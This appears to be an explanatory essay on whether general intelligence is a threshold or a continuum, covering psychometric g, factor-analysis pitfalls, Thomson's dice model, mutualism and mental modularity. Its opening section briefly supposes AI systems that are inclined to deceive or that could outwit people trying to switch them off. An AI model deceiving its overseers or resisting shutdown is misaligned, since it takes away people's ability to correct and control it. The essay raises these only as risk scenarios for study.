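# Is general intelligence a threshold or a continuum, and what does the answer mean for AI risk?

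## What "general intelligence", "threshold" and "continuum" mean

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Most people think humans have it and pocket calculators don't. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They disagree about whether general intelligence is a threshold or a continuum. The threshold claim is that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that minds with it differ in kind from minds without it. The continuum claim is that generality (the range of different problems that one agent can solve or learn to solve) comes in degrees, with no point at which a mind changes in kind.

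The answer matters for AI risk because it affects how much people can learn about the dangers in advance. If there is a threshold, systems below it are probably too weak to do great harm, but also too unlike the systems above it to teach researchers much about them. A safety method that worked on every earlier system might fail on the first one to cross the threshold, with no chance to try again. If generality instead grows by degrees, there should be in-between systems that are fairly general and somewhat inclined to deceive, but not yet good at it. Researchers could catch these systems, study them and correct their methods. A continuum wouldn't guarantee safety, since people could also lose control of the world gradually, but it would make evidence from existing models more useful.

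Nobody can test either claim without first saying what "general intelligence" refers to, and the phrase has at least three uses.

### Three senses of the term

Psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores. Individuals who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a statistic called the general factor, or *g*, summarises that tendency. One such factor explains about 40% of the variation in human test performance, and between 30% and 60% in several recent animal studies, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird species. The factor describes differences within a population, so a species whose members were all equally brilliant would have no *g*.

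The phrase can also mean how many kinds of problem an agent can solve now. Or it can mean a capacity to learn, particularly in domains that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the agent for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) separates definitions of AGI based on what a system can do out of the box from those based on what it can learn to do. OpenAI's definition is of the first kind, since it refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which puts it in the second group.

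A system can easily have broad abilities without being good at learning, or the reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give an example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may get to the hardware store faster, but Beth can get to places she has never driven to. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows.

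*Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* (Finke, Scheiner and colleagues, 2023) reports from the team's earlier work that honeybees which were good at telling two sights apart were also good at learning a rule about how objects are arranged in space. Skill with sights did not clearly go together with skill with smells. So there may be a factor for visual learning in bees, but this is poor evidence for a *g*. A bee's breadth is small by human standards, though it includes finding flowers and getting home again. Bees can also learn, as 27 of 33 free-flying bees did when they worked out which of two similar yellow cardboard squares came with sugar water. Evolution did not prepare them for cardboard, but foraging bees routinely choose the colours that lead to food.

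A chimpanzee ranks higher on each count, though there is some doubt about the factor. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, gave five tasks to 43 captive great apes, including chimpanzees, every two weeks for a year and a half. They found stable differences between individuals and correlations between abilities across tasks, whereas an earlier study they cite found only low correlations in chimpanzees. The tasks ranged from following a person's gaze to choosing the larger of two piles of food, which gives some idea of the animals' breadth. Another task, which gives some idea of their learning, had an experimenter shake an empty cup, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other one. The apes performed at chance for most of the first half of the study, then improved slowly through the second.

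The question about *g* makes no sense for a single Go program, since one program is not a population. Even with a hundred Go programs, there would be only one game to test them on, so there would be nothing to correlate. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that overtook the best human players, had almost no breadth, because it could only play Go. In the learning sense, its generality depends on whether one assesses the finished player, which could not learn to do anything else, or the method behind it, which could. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of the same algorithm went on to break records in chess and to excel at Atari video games. No variant of Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, did anything similar.

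Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same problem on a larger scale. A population of models can have a general factor, just as a population of people can, but a single model's abilities are extremely broad and uneven. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to make mistakes that few humans would make. They note that models already beat the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't justify the conclusions it might justify about a person. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly argue that puzzle-style benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) fail to predict how well a model will summarise a text or write code.

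In training, a model can learn about almost any domain that people have written about, and afterward it can pick up a new task from instructions within a conversation. Learning from experience, as an employee does, is a different ability. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thought in mid-2026 that models still lacked this ability, even though their reasoning kept getting more general.

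### Where a threshold could lie

"Threshold" is similarly loose. It could refer to a component that a mind either has or lacks, such as a way of planning with any model of the world the mind can build. It could refer to a jump in measured ability, where test scores stay flat as a brain or a model grows and then rise sharply. Or it could refer to effects on the world, where a mind becomes able to do something that a slightly weaker one could not do at all, such as outwit everyone who is trying to switch it off.

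A threshold in one of these places does not imply a threshold in the others. A new mechanism may start out feeble and leave the scores where they were. And a cause that grows quite smoothly can have a very steep effect. One participant in an online debate about AGI offered the geometric series as a model of this. Let some first improvement be worth *a*, and let each improvement make possible a further one that is worth *r* times as much. The total is

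S = a + ar + ar² + ar³ + …

Multiplying by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so rS = S − a, and therefore S = a/(1 − r) for any *r* between 0 and 1.

| r | Total | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a | – |
| 0.6 | 2.5a | 0.5a |
| 0.7 | 3.33a | 0.83a |
| 0.8 | 5a | 1.67a |
| 0.9 | 10a | 5a |
| 1 | no finite value | – |

The steps in *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 are all the same size, but the first adds half of *a* to the total and the last adds five times *a*. Only *r* changes, and only slightly at each step, yet someone who saw just the totals might conclude that something new had been added near the end.

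The last row of the table assumes a process that runs forever. If the series stops after ten rounds, the totals for *r* equal to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are about 6.5a, 10a and 16a, with no sharp jump between them. After a hundred rounds, they are about 10a, 100a and 138,000a. So whether the critical value looks like a threshold depends on how long improvements can keep producing further improvements before something else limits them, such as money, electricity or the need to run slow experiments. This toy model shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce a steep change in its effect, but it is not evidence that intelligence behaves this way.

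One can reject a threshold in the mechanism of intelligence and still worry about one in its effects, as the essay *general intelligence is not that definite* does. It describes human thought as a growing collection of words, concepts, methods and tools, and argues that nobody can give a principled reason for drawing the line at one point in its growth. On this view, the capacity to take in new ways of thinking can't provide the line either, because it is made of the same things and grows in the same way. But the essay still treats an artificial system smarter than all of humanity as a natural point for alarm. That seems right, though this threshold depends on how capable humanity happens to be and doesn't mark a natural division between kinds of mind.

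### The denial that general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun thinks that general intelligence does not exist, and so cannot have a threshold. On a podcast in December 2025, the Turing Award winner, who was then about to leave Meta as its chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS". He argues that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes his reason, which is that we are general across the problems we can imagine, but there are many we cannot imagine. LeCun gave chess as an example of a problem that humans can imagine but are bad at, because they lack the memory to search through many branching lines of play.

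The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the brain's architecture is general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can run any program. He also found it striking that humans invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

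The following February, LeCun, Goldfeder and two colleagues published *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which replies to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him. They deny that they are confusing anything and argue that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

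The point about Turing machines is fair. An office computer from 1990 could also run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody thought it was intelligent. But the argument from the tiny sliver is weaker than it seems. There are 1,024 possible ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 rules for turning those answers into a single yes or no, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern and can be stated only by listing almost all 1,024 outputs. No learner can predict the outputs it has not seen. An insect, a human and a superintelligence would all fail equally, so this failure is not evidence that human minds are narrow.

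The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues restate it in terms of energy, arguing that if a learner divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks, the share for each goes to zero. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. If learning algebra helps with physics, a general learner may lose little by spreading its effort, or even gain. The theorem covers all possible problems, so it doesn't settle how much real problems have in common, which is an empirical question.

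"Superhuman adaptable intelligence", the proposed replacement for AGI, is fairly close to what Hassabis defends. It means an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can fill in gaps where humans are incapable. This is general intelligence in the learning sense, limited to important tasks, though its proponents object to calling it general. They also hold that AI need not be general to be powerful. If so, it need not be general to be dangerous either, and denying that intelligence is general does little to reassure people worried about AI risk. The two sides also largely agreed about the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis and LeCun both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

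Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It site, distinguish general intelligence from perfect intelligence. They agree with LeCun that human intelligence is not universal and that people cannot match the best chess programs, but they think little follows from this. They compare humans with falcons and sperm whales, which are each good at a kind of diving the other cannot do. Humans have flown faster than falcons and gone deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed, although their ancestors faced no engineering problem much harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans are immensely more general than Deep Blue, even though there are things no human can learn.

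Chilson and Schwitzgebel use some of the same examples for the opposite purpose. They list the deep sea and the middle of the sky among the places where human plans quickly fail, as a reminder that every mind depends on its surroundings. A person in the ocean without a submarine would obviously fail, but people learned to build submarines, and that ought to count in the learning sense of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. But they reject a single scale, because there are very many possible goals and environments and every way of weighting them is arbitrary. They conclude that there is no definitive threshold.

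Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very alarmed about AI, also say that generality "admits of degrees". They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot quantify the range of environments and challenges that a more general mind can handle, so calling a mind "immensely more general" is for now a judgment rather than a measurement.

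## What a general factor is and what it can show

The statistical case for general intelligence began with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He studied 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom were learning music. He collected their class rankings in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical talent. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Then he calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation is 1 if plotting one set of scores against the other gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling straight line, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

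| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Surprisingly, musical talent correlated more closely with mathematics than with the ability to distinguish pitches. Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", though he wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted this as a general principle.

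Twenty-two boys is a tiny sample, but the pattern has held up. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call it robust across different tasks and populations. Its cause is much more controversial.

### The first principal component

Researchers often summarise a positive manifold with its first principal component. They rescale the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that *k* tests have a total variance of *k*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between individuals, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, and dividing that by *k* gives the component's share of the total variance.

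For Spearman's table, the largest eigenvalue is about 4.1 out of 6, a share of 68%. The share is typically 40–60% in human test batteries (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). A component can take a large share even when the tests have little in common, so these figures are weaker evidence of a single ability than they seem.

The easiest case to work out is one where every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*. No test is special, so the best weights are equal, and each is 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1/k times the sum of every number in the full correlation table. That table has *k* ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) copies of *r* elsewhere, so

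largest eigenvalue = (k + k(k − 1)r)/k = 1 + (k − 1)r

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found an average correlation of 0.185 in their meta-analysis of animal studies, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* If *r* is 0.185 and there are six tests, the largest eigenvalue is 1.925, which is 32% of the total variation. But the square of 0.185 is 0.034, so an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another. Even if a single common cause produced all the correlations, it would account for 18.5% of the variation in each test.

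The gap arises because the first component always gets something for free. Six completely uncorrelated tests have six eigenvalues of 1, so any component takes a sixth of the variance, or 17%. The free share is larger when there are fewer tests:

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0.185 | Share if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 50% |
| 3 | 46% | 33% |
| 6 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 27% | 10% |
| 20 | 23% | 5% |

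So an animal study with three tests can report a first component as large as the human one even when its tests are only weakly related. Researchers who study animals often call a factor *g* if it explains more than 30% of the variance, according to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*. The first component of the six weakly related tests in the example would exceed that threshold.

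### Small samples and parallel analysis

Small samples inflate the first component's share of the variance further. With 20 animals, the measured correlation between two unrelated tests varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is larger than the correlation of 0.185 in the example. The first component's weights are chosen to capture as much variance as possible, so they also pick up these chance correlations. Six unrelated tests on 20 animals will typically produce a first component with around 30% of the variance, when the true figure is 17%.

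This sample size is realistic, since studies that look for a single factor in animals have typically had fewer than 20 animals. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier studies of this kind. Each had 15 correlations, the number that six tests produce, of which 6, 8 and 12 respectively were below 0.25.

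The usual guard is parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965. A researcher shuffles the scores on each test separately among the animals, which keeps the scores the same but removes any link between an animal's results on different tests. The researcher then calculates the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. If the largest eigenvalue of the real data exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example, a share of 32% would stand out with 200 animals, where chance would produce only a little over 20%, but not with 20 animals.

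An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1. This is useless for deciding whether there is a first component, because the eigenvalues always average 1, so the largest is above 1 unless every correlation in the sample is exactly zero.

Parallel analysis doesn't show where the correlations come from. If some animals are hungrier than others, and so try harder on every test with a food reward, the resulting factor may easily pass parallel analysis.

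### Four explanations of a positive manifold

Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Hardly anyone disputes that psychometric *g* exists in humans. It has at least four possible explanations, and only the first one below requires a single underlying capacity.

**A common cause.** On Spearman's theory, a score on any test is due partly to *g* and partly to something specific to that test. If one test correlates *a* with *g*, another correlates *b*, and their specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between the two tests is *ab*. This prediction can be checked with four tests, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same answer for every split, since it is always the product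 of all four tests' correlations with *g*. For French, English, maths and music in Spearman's table, the three products are 0.34, 0.36 and 0.34. Other sets of four fit less well. Spearman later proposed "mental energy" as the cause, and more recent candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. As of 2006, according to van der Maas and colleagues, there was ample evidence that such things matter to intelligence, but none was generally accepted as the single cause of *g*.

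Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's evidence did not require a general factor. He invented ten "tests", and a boy's score on each was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test and 36 counted toward several. No die counted toward more than five tests, so none was common to all ten. Two tests correlate if they share dice. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

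Thomson and some students threw the full set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy. Every correlation had a positive expected value, but a few of the weakest came out slightly negative, as one would expect with so few boys. Thomson then applied Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, and got 1.04. He concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller factors, but he did not conclude that general ability was a fiction.

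Thomson admitted that the dice were a special arrangement. In later versions of the theory, the mind contains very many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the bonds and another uses a fraction *q*, they will share a fraction of about *pq*, and the expected correlation is pq/√(pq) = √p × √q. This is the product of two numbers, one for each test, as in Spearman's theory.

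Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided *g* into parts. That seems a fair criticism of the random bonds, but it doesn't apply to the original dice, because each die was irrelevant to at least half of the tests.

**Abilities that help each other grow.** Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Good lakes may be better than bad ones in every respect that an ecologist measures, without there being any single quantity of lake quality, because a healthy population of one species helps others to thrive. Similarly, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies help the child make more of a limited memory. In their model, which they call mutualism, each ability *x* grows according to

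dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where *a* is a growth rate, *K* is the level that the ability would reach on its own, *M* is the strength of the help it gets from each other ability, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own level plus a contribution from all the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They set *M* to 0.05 and drew the values of *K* independently, with an average of 3, so that someone with a high *K* for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high *K* for language. The finished abilities averaged about 12, and they correlated at close to 0.5. By the formula above, that gives a first component with about 53% of the variance, well within the human range.

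In this model, two people can have the same score on the general factor for different reasons. One may have started with an unusually good memory and the other with a gift for language, and each advantage then spread to the person's other abilities.

**Shared executive processes.** Process overlap theory, proposed in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a test draws on several executive attention processes, which are useful for problems of every kind, and on processes specific to its subject matter. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they use the same pool of general processes. Two verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more closely with each other than with a test of mental rotation. This would explain the clusters of related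 tests that psychologists find within the positive manifold.

The theory includes several general processes, but none of them is *g*. Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores on this basis, with no single general ability, and a model with a general factor still fitted the results. Their paper *What Is IQ?* describes IQ as an index that summarises many abilities rather than a measurement of an underlying trait.

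### What evidence could separate them

More correlations of the same kind will not help much to explain the general factor. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Spearman's theory and a modern version of Thomson's are statistically indistinguishable, even though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works. One version of the mutualism model is also equivalent to a model with a single factor. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to see what happens when people's abilities change.

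Training or injury might provide such evidence. If there is a common cause, practice that improves vocabulary without affecting *g* should leave reasoning unchanged. In the mutualism simulation, raising the *K* of one ability by 1 point would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by 0.19. Process overlap theory suggests that training an executive process should improve performance on nearly all tests, while training a verbal process should help mainly on verbal tests.

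According to van der Maas and colleagues, the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck made three objections to Thomson's theory. One was that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas damage to a mind made of widely shared bonds should make it a little worse at many things. The others were that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, and that some tests with little obvious overlap correlate strongly while similar ones, such as repeating digits forward and backward, correlate only modestly. Specific impairments are easier to explain under process overlap theory, which includes specialised processes that an injury could affect alone.

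If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other, as mutualism holds, *g* should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged from 2 and a half to 90. The general factor did strengthen until about age 10, but only slightly, and much or all of the rise seemed to be due to differences in the number of tests each age group took. The study did not confirm mutualism, though it had important limitations. Finding a biological quantity that closely matched *g* would make a common cause more plausible, and the long failure to find one is some evidence for the alternatives.

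### Why *g* does not settle whether there is a threshold

Even if we knew what causes *g*, we might learn little about whether general intelligence is a threshold or a continuum. A correlation depends only on how far each individual is from the group's average, so a species whose members were all equally brilliant would have no *g*. Similarly, if every boy in Spearman's class had scored 50 marks higher on every test, the correlations would be the same. So if some mechanism makes all humans far more general than other animals, and helps them all equally, it would not affect the correlations between human test scores.

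The way psychologists design tests makes this worse. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that test designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, because such questions reveal no differences between people. But to find a threshold between humans and other animals, one would look at the things that every human can do and no other animal can.

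A group with no general intelligence can also have a strong *g*. If some pocket calculators in a box had failing circuits that caused errors in every kind of calculation, scores on addition, multiplication and square roots would all correlate, and the calculators would have a general factor. Likewise, a general factor across AI models does not by itself show that any of them has general intelligence.

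Suppose a threshold split a group in half, so that one half had an all-or-nothing capacity and the other did not. Suppose too that having it raised every test score by two standard deviations, as measured within each half, and that the tests were otherwise unrelated. Every pair of tests would then correlate at 0.5. A capacity that varied smoothly from person to person could produce the same correlations and the same first component. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at the distribution of people's average scores, which, with enough tests, would have two humps if there were a threshold.

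Yudkowsky makes a related point by imagining a "Fly-Q" that ranks individual pigeons by speed and turning ability. Someone who wanted to build the first flying machine would learn little from it and would ask instead how birds stay in the air at all. He thinks people who want to understand general intelligence should likewise ask what separates humans from chimpanzees rather than what separates one human from another.

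He concedes that *g* is some evidence for general intelligence, since there would probably be no IQ without it, but he thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is much stronger evidence. *g* may be slightly weaker evidence than he allows. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false, and Thomson could produce a general factor using dice.

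## What a mental module is and whether modules rule out general ability

Some psychologists think the mind consists of modules, mental mechanisms that each specialise in one kind of problem. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. If they are right, a human may differ from a chess program mainly in having more modules, and there may be no general ability that could have a threshold or lie on a continuum. Whether modules rule out general ability depends on how "module" is defined.

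### Two meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic definition in 1983. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, list his eight criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles only one kind of input |
| Mandatory processing | It runs whether or not one wants it to |
| High speed | It produces its output quickly |
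| Shallow outputs | Its output is simple and needs little processing |
| Limited accessibility | The rest of the mind cannot inspect its workings |
| Characteristic development | It emerges reliably without explicit learning |
| Fixed neural architecture | It depends on particular brain circuits |
| Encapsulation | Other knowledge and thoughts do not affect it |

Fodor required a module to meet these criteria only to "some interesting extent". The standard example of modularity is an optical illusion in which two equal lines can look unequal if arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because what the person knows does not reach the part of the mind that judges the lengths. Fodor thought perception and language worked like this but reasoning did not, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant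 to a conclusion.

Cosmides, Tooby, Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban define a module more loosely, as any mechanism with a specialised function. It need not be fast, automatic or confined to one part of the brain, and it can learn. Lewis, Al-Shawaf and Anderson defend this usage in a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' article. They complain that Burkart and colleagues treat learning as evidence against specialised mechanisms, when many of the mechanisms that evolutionary psychologists propose exist to learn something.

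Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely of modules. Under Fodor's definition of a module, this is a bold claim that is hard to reconcile with the human ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The looser definition makes it a much weaker claim, which is compatible with general intelligence, as Burkart and colleagues point out. For example, a mechanism for learning which actions cause which effects has a specialised function but would be useful for nearly everything.

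### Why evolution might build specialists

The evolutionary argument for modules is that when a species faces the same problem in every generation, natural selection can favour an inborn solution, so each animal doesn't have to work it out for itself. Inborn solutions are quick and reliable, and they don't always need a large brain, since insects and fish do some sophisticated things with very small ones. A mind made of separate parts may also be easier for selection to improve, because a change to one part won't disrupt the others.

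Such solutions can be very rigid. When something interrupts a digging wasp as it measures a hole for its larva, the wasp has to start the whole sequence again.

A general-purpose mind also has difficulties that a specialist avoids. It has to work out which sights and sounds are relevant, then how to respond. An animal that can choose among ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible sequences to consider, and it may have little time if a predator is near. Some of the events it needs to learn from may also happen too rarely for it to learn much.

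These difficulties show that a mind needs some built-in guidance, but that guidance need not be a Fodorian module. Burkart and colleagues suggest that inborn biases and social learning could steer a general ability. A hungry animal might notice small red things more easily, which would help it find berries without determining how it picks them. A young animal that follows and copies its mother will mostly attend to things that matter, since she has survived to adulthood. Burkart and colleagues also doubt that modules evolve more easily. Even in invertebrates, there is little evidence that each behaviour has its own set of neurons, and new functions seem to come mostly from reusing old tissue.

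The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald give a more direct reply. According to Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, they argue that selection can build a module only if animals meet the same situation repeatedly. For example, winter after winter may kill the birds that do not store food efficiently. Innovation deals with new problems by definition, so selection cannot have built a module for each of them. Milk bottles were too recent for selection to have built a module for opening them, but in 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening bottles on doorsteps and drinking the cream. By 1949, tits were doing this in hundreds of places across England, Wales and Ireland.

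This argument rules out a module for opening milk bottles, but not a module that happens to work on them. Tits tear at bark to find insects, and the same movements may have been good enough for a bottle top. Algebra and submarines are harder to explain this way because they seem to need long chains of new steps. Nordli and Todd add that novelty recurs. A particular den's position doesn't last long enough for knowledge of it to evolve, but every generation has to learn where its den is. Selection can therefore favour an ability to learn whatever stays the same for part of a lifetime. Like a module, that ability would be a product of recurrent problems, but it could be quite general.

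### Nausea, hidden food and reading

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment that is hard to explain if rats are completely general learners. They gave rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a light and a noise whenever a rat licked it. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Later, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Both cues had come before both kinds of harm, so a learner with no expectations about the world should have linked each cue equally to each harm. The bias is useful in the wild, where bad food causes nausea much more often than lights do.

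Whether the rats have a module is less clear, because they had to learn which flavour to avoid rather than inheriting a fear of it. One could describe this as a specialised learning mechanism, which is a module in the looser sense, or as a general learning mechanism with an inborn bias, which is how Burkart and colleagues treat it. Both descriptions predict the same result, so the experiment does not favour either.

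Birds that store food are better evidence for specialized modules. They have excellent memories for where and when they hid it, and Burkart and colleagues report that adaptations of this kind typically do not help with problems they did not evolve for. Even so, a bird has to learn a new set of hiding places each year. Some food-storing birds also do well on tests of planning and of waiting for a better reward, and they may just be using their food-storing module to do so. Pepperberg replies that parrots, which do not store food, pass the same tests, so a bird can pass without such a module. Crows and jays, which do store food, may still rely on theirs, because two species may solve the same problem in different ways.

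Reading looks very much like a Fodorian module. A literate adult recognises words quickly, cannot explain how, and cannot choose to stop. If the word "blue" appears in red ink, people are slower to name the colour of the ink because they cannot help reading the word. Reading also depends on much the same brain region in most people. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently few people could read, so evolution has had almost no opportunity to build a mechanism for it. Reading clearly fails only Fodor's criterion that a module should emerge without explicit learning. Similarly, a chess master sees at a glance which pieces are under attack, while a beginner has to work it out slowly.

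### Primary and secondary modules

Burkart and colleagues call skills like these secondary modules. An animal acquires a secondary module by learning, often with effort, and practises it until it becomes automatic. The contents depend on what the animal has had a chance to learn, so they vary between individuals and populations. A primary module is a product of natural selection that develops automatically and has much the same contents in every member of the species. One example is the tendency of young cats to use hunting movements on small moving objects.

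Tool use provides an example of a secondary module. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

A scientist who tested only adults could therefore find many fast, automatic and separate skills and wrongly conclude that the mind had no general ability, when one general way of learning might have produced them all. Brain scans may not help much either. Nordli and Todd point out that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, encode both the fixed sequence in which rats groom themselves and the routes that rats learn through a maze.

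Evidence about how a skill develops is more useful. If young animals acquire it slowly, or if populations that live in similar conditions differ in it, it is probably secondary. The most powerful test is to have one species or population raise the young of another. Amici, Call and Aureli cite an experiment in which the company young macaques grew up in changed how readily they made up after fights, a trait biologists usually consider typical of the species. Researchers can also test chicks and ducklings soon after they hatch, before they have learned much.

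Even this sometimes gives no clear answer. Jacobs and Gärdenfors note that kittens can wait for the right moment to pounce and remember where they last saw an object, so their hunting "module" already works together with self-control and memory. Ducklings follow the first moving thing they see, which is a textbook instinct, yet they can apply it to the abstract relation of being the same or different. Jacobs and Gärdenfors conclude that specific and general cognition are two ends of a scale. Some modules psychologists have proposed for humans may belong in the middle, such as face recognition, which depends partly on experience.

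### What each view predicts for test scores

Correlations between tests can't settle whether a mind is a set of independent modules or has a general ability. An animal that is good at one task should be more likely to be good at others if it has a general ability, and no more likely if its modules are independent, but both predictions can fail.

A general ability can produce scores with no correlation if animals specialise. Suppose that an animal's score on a skill is its learning speed multiplied by the percentage of its practice time that it spends on that skill, divided by 100. Four animals divide their practice between cracking nuts and finding their way around:

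| Learning speed | Practice on nuts | Nut score | Navigation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 60% | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 40% | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Learning speed is completely general here, and the fast learners are 50% faster than the slow ones. But the correlation between the two scores is −0.02, when it would have been 1 if all four animals had divided their time equally. Burkart and colleagues warn that unequal practice could hide a general factor in small studies of primates, whose upbringings often differ. They recommend testing animals with similar histories and avoiding tasks such as tool use, which some animals may have practiced for years.

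Modules can also produce correlated scores if they share parts. Ramus argues that each test draws on several mental functions, each function depends on several properties of the brain, and each gene active in the brain influences several of those properties. This extends Thomson's argument from tests to biology, with genes in place of dice. The correlation comes from how the modules were built, so it could arise even if they were perfectly encapsulated, with no information passing between them.

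Genes shared between modules would not produce positive correlations between abilities if they often helped one module while harming another. Arden and Zietsch argue that this should be uncommon because random changes to a complex system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects two abilities will tend to damage both. They therefore expect a general factor in most animal species, whether or not the animals have any general intelligence.

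| View of the mind | Expected correlations between tests |
|---|---|
| Modules with nothing in common | About zero |
| Modules that share genes or other parts | Positive |
| General learning, similar upbringing | Positive |
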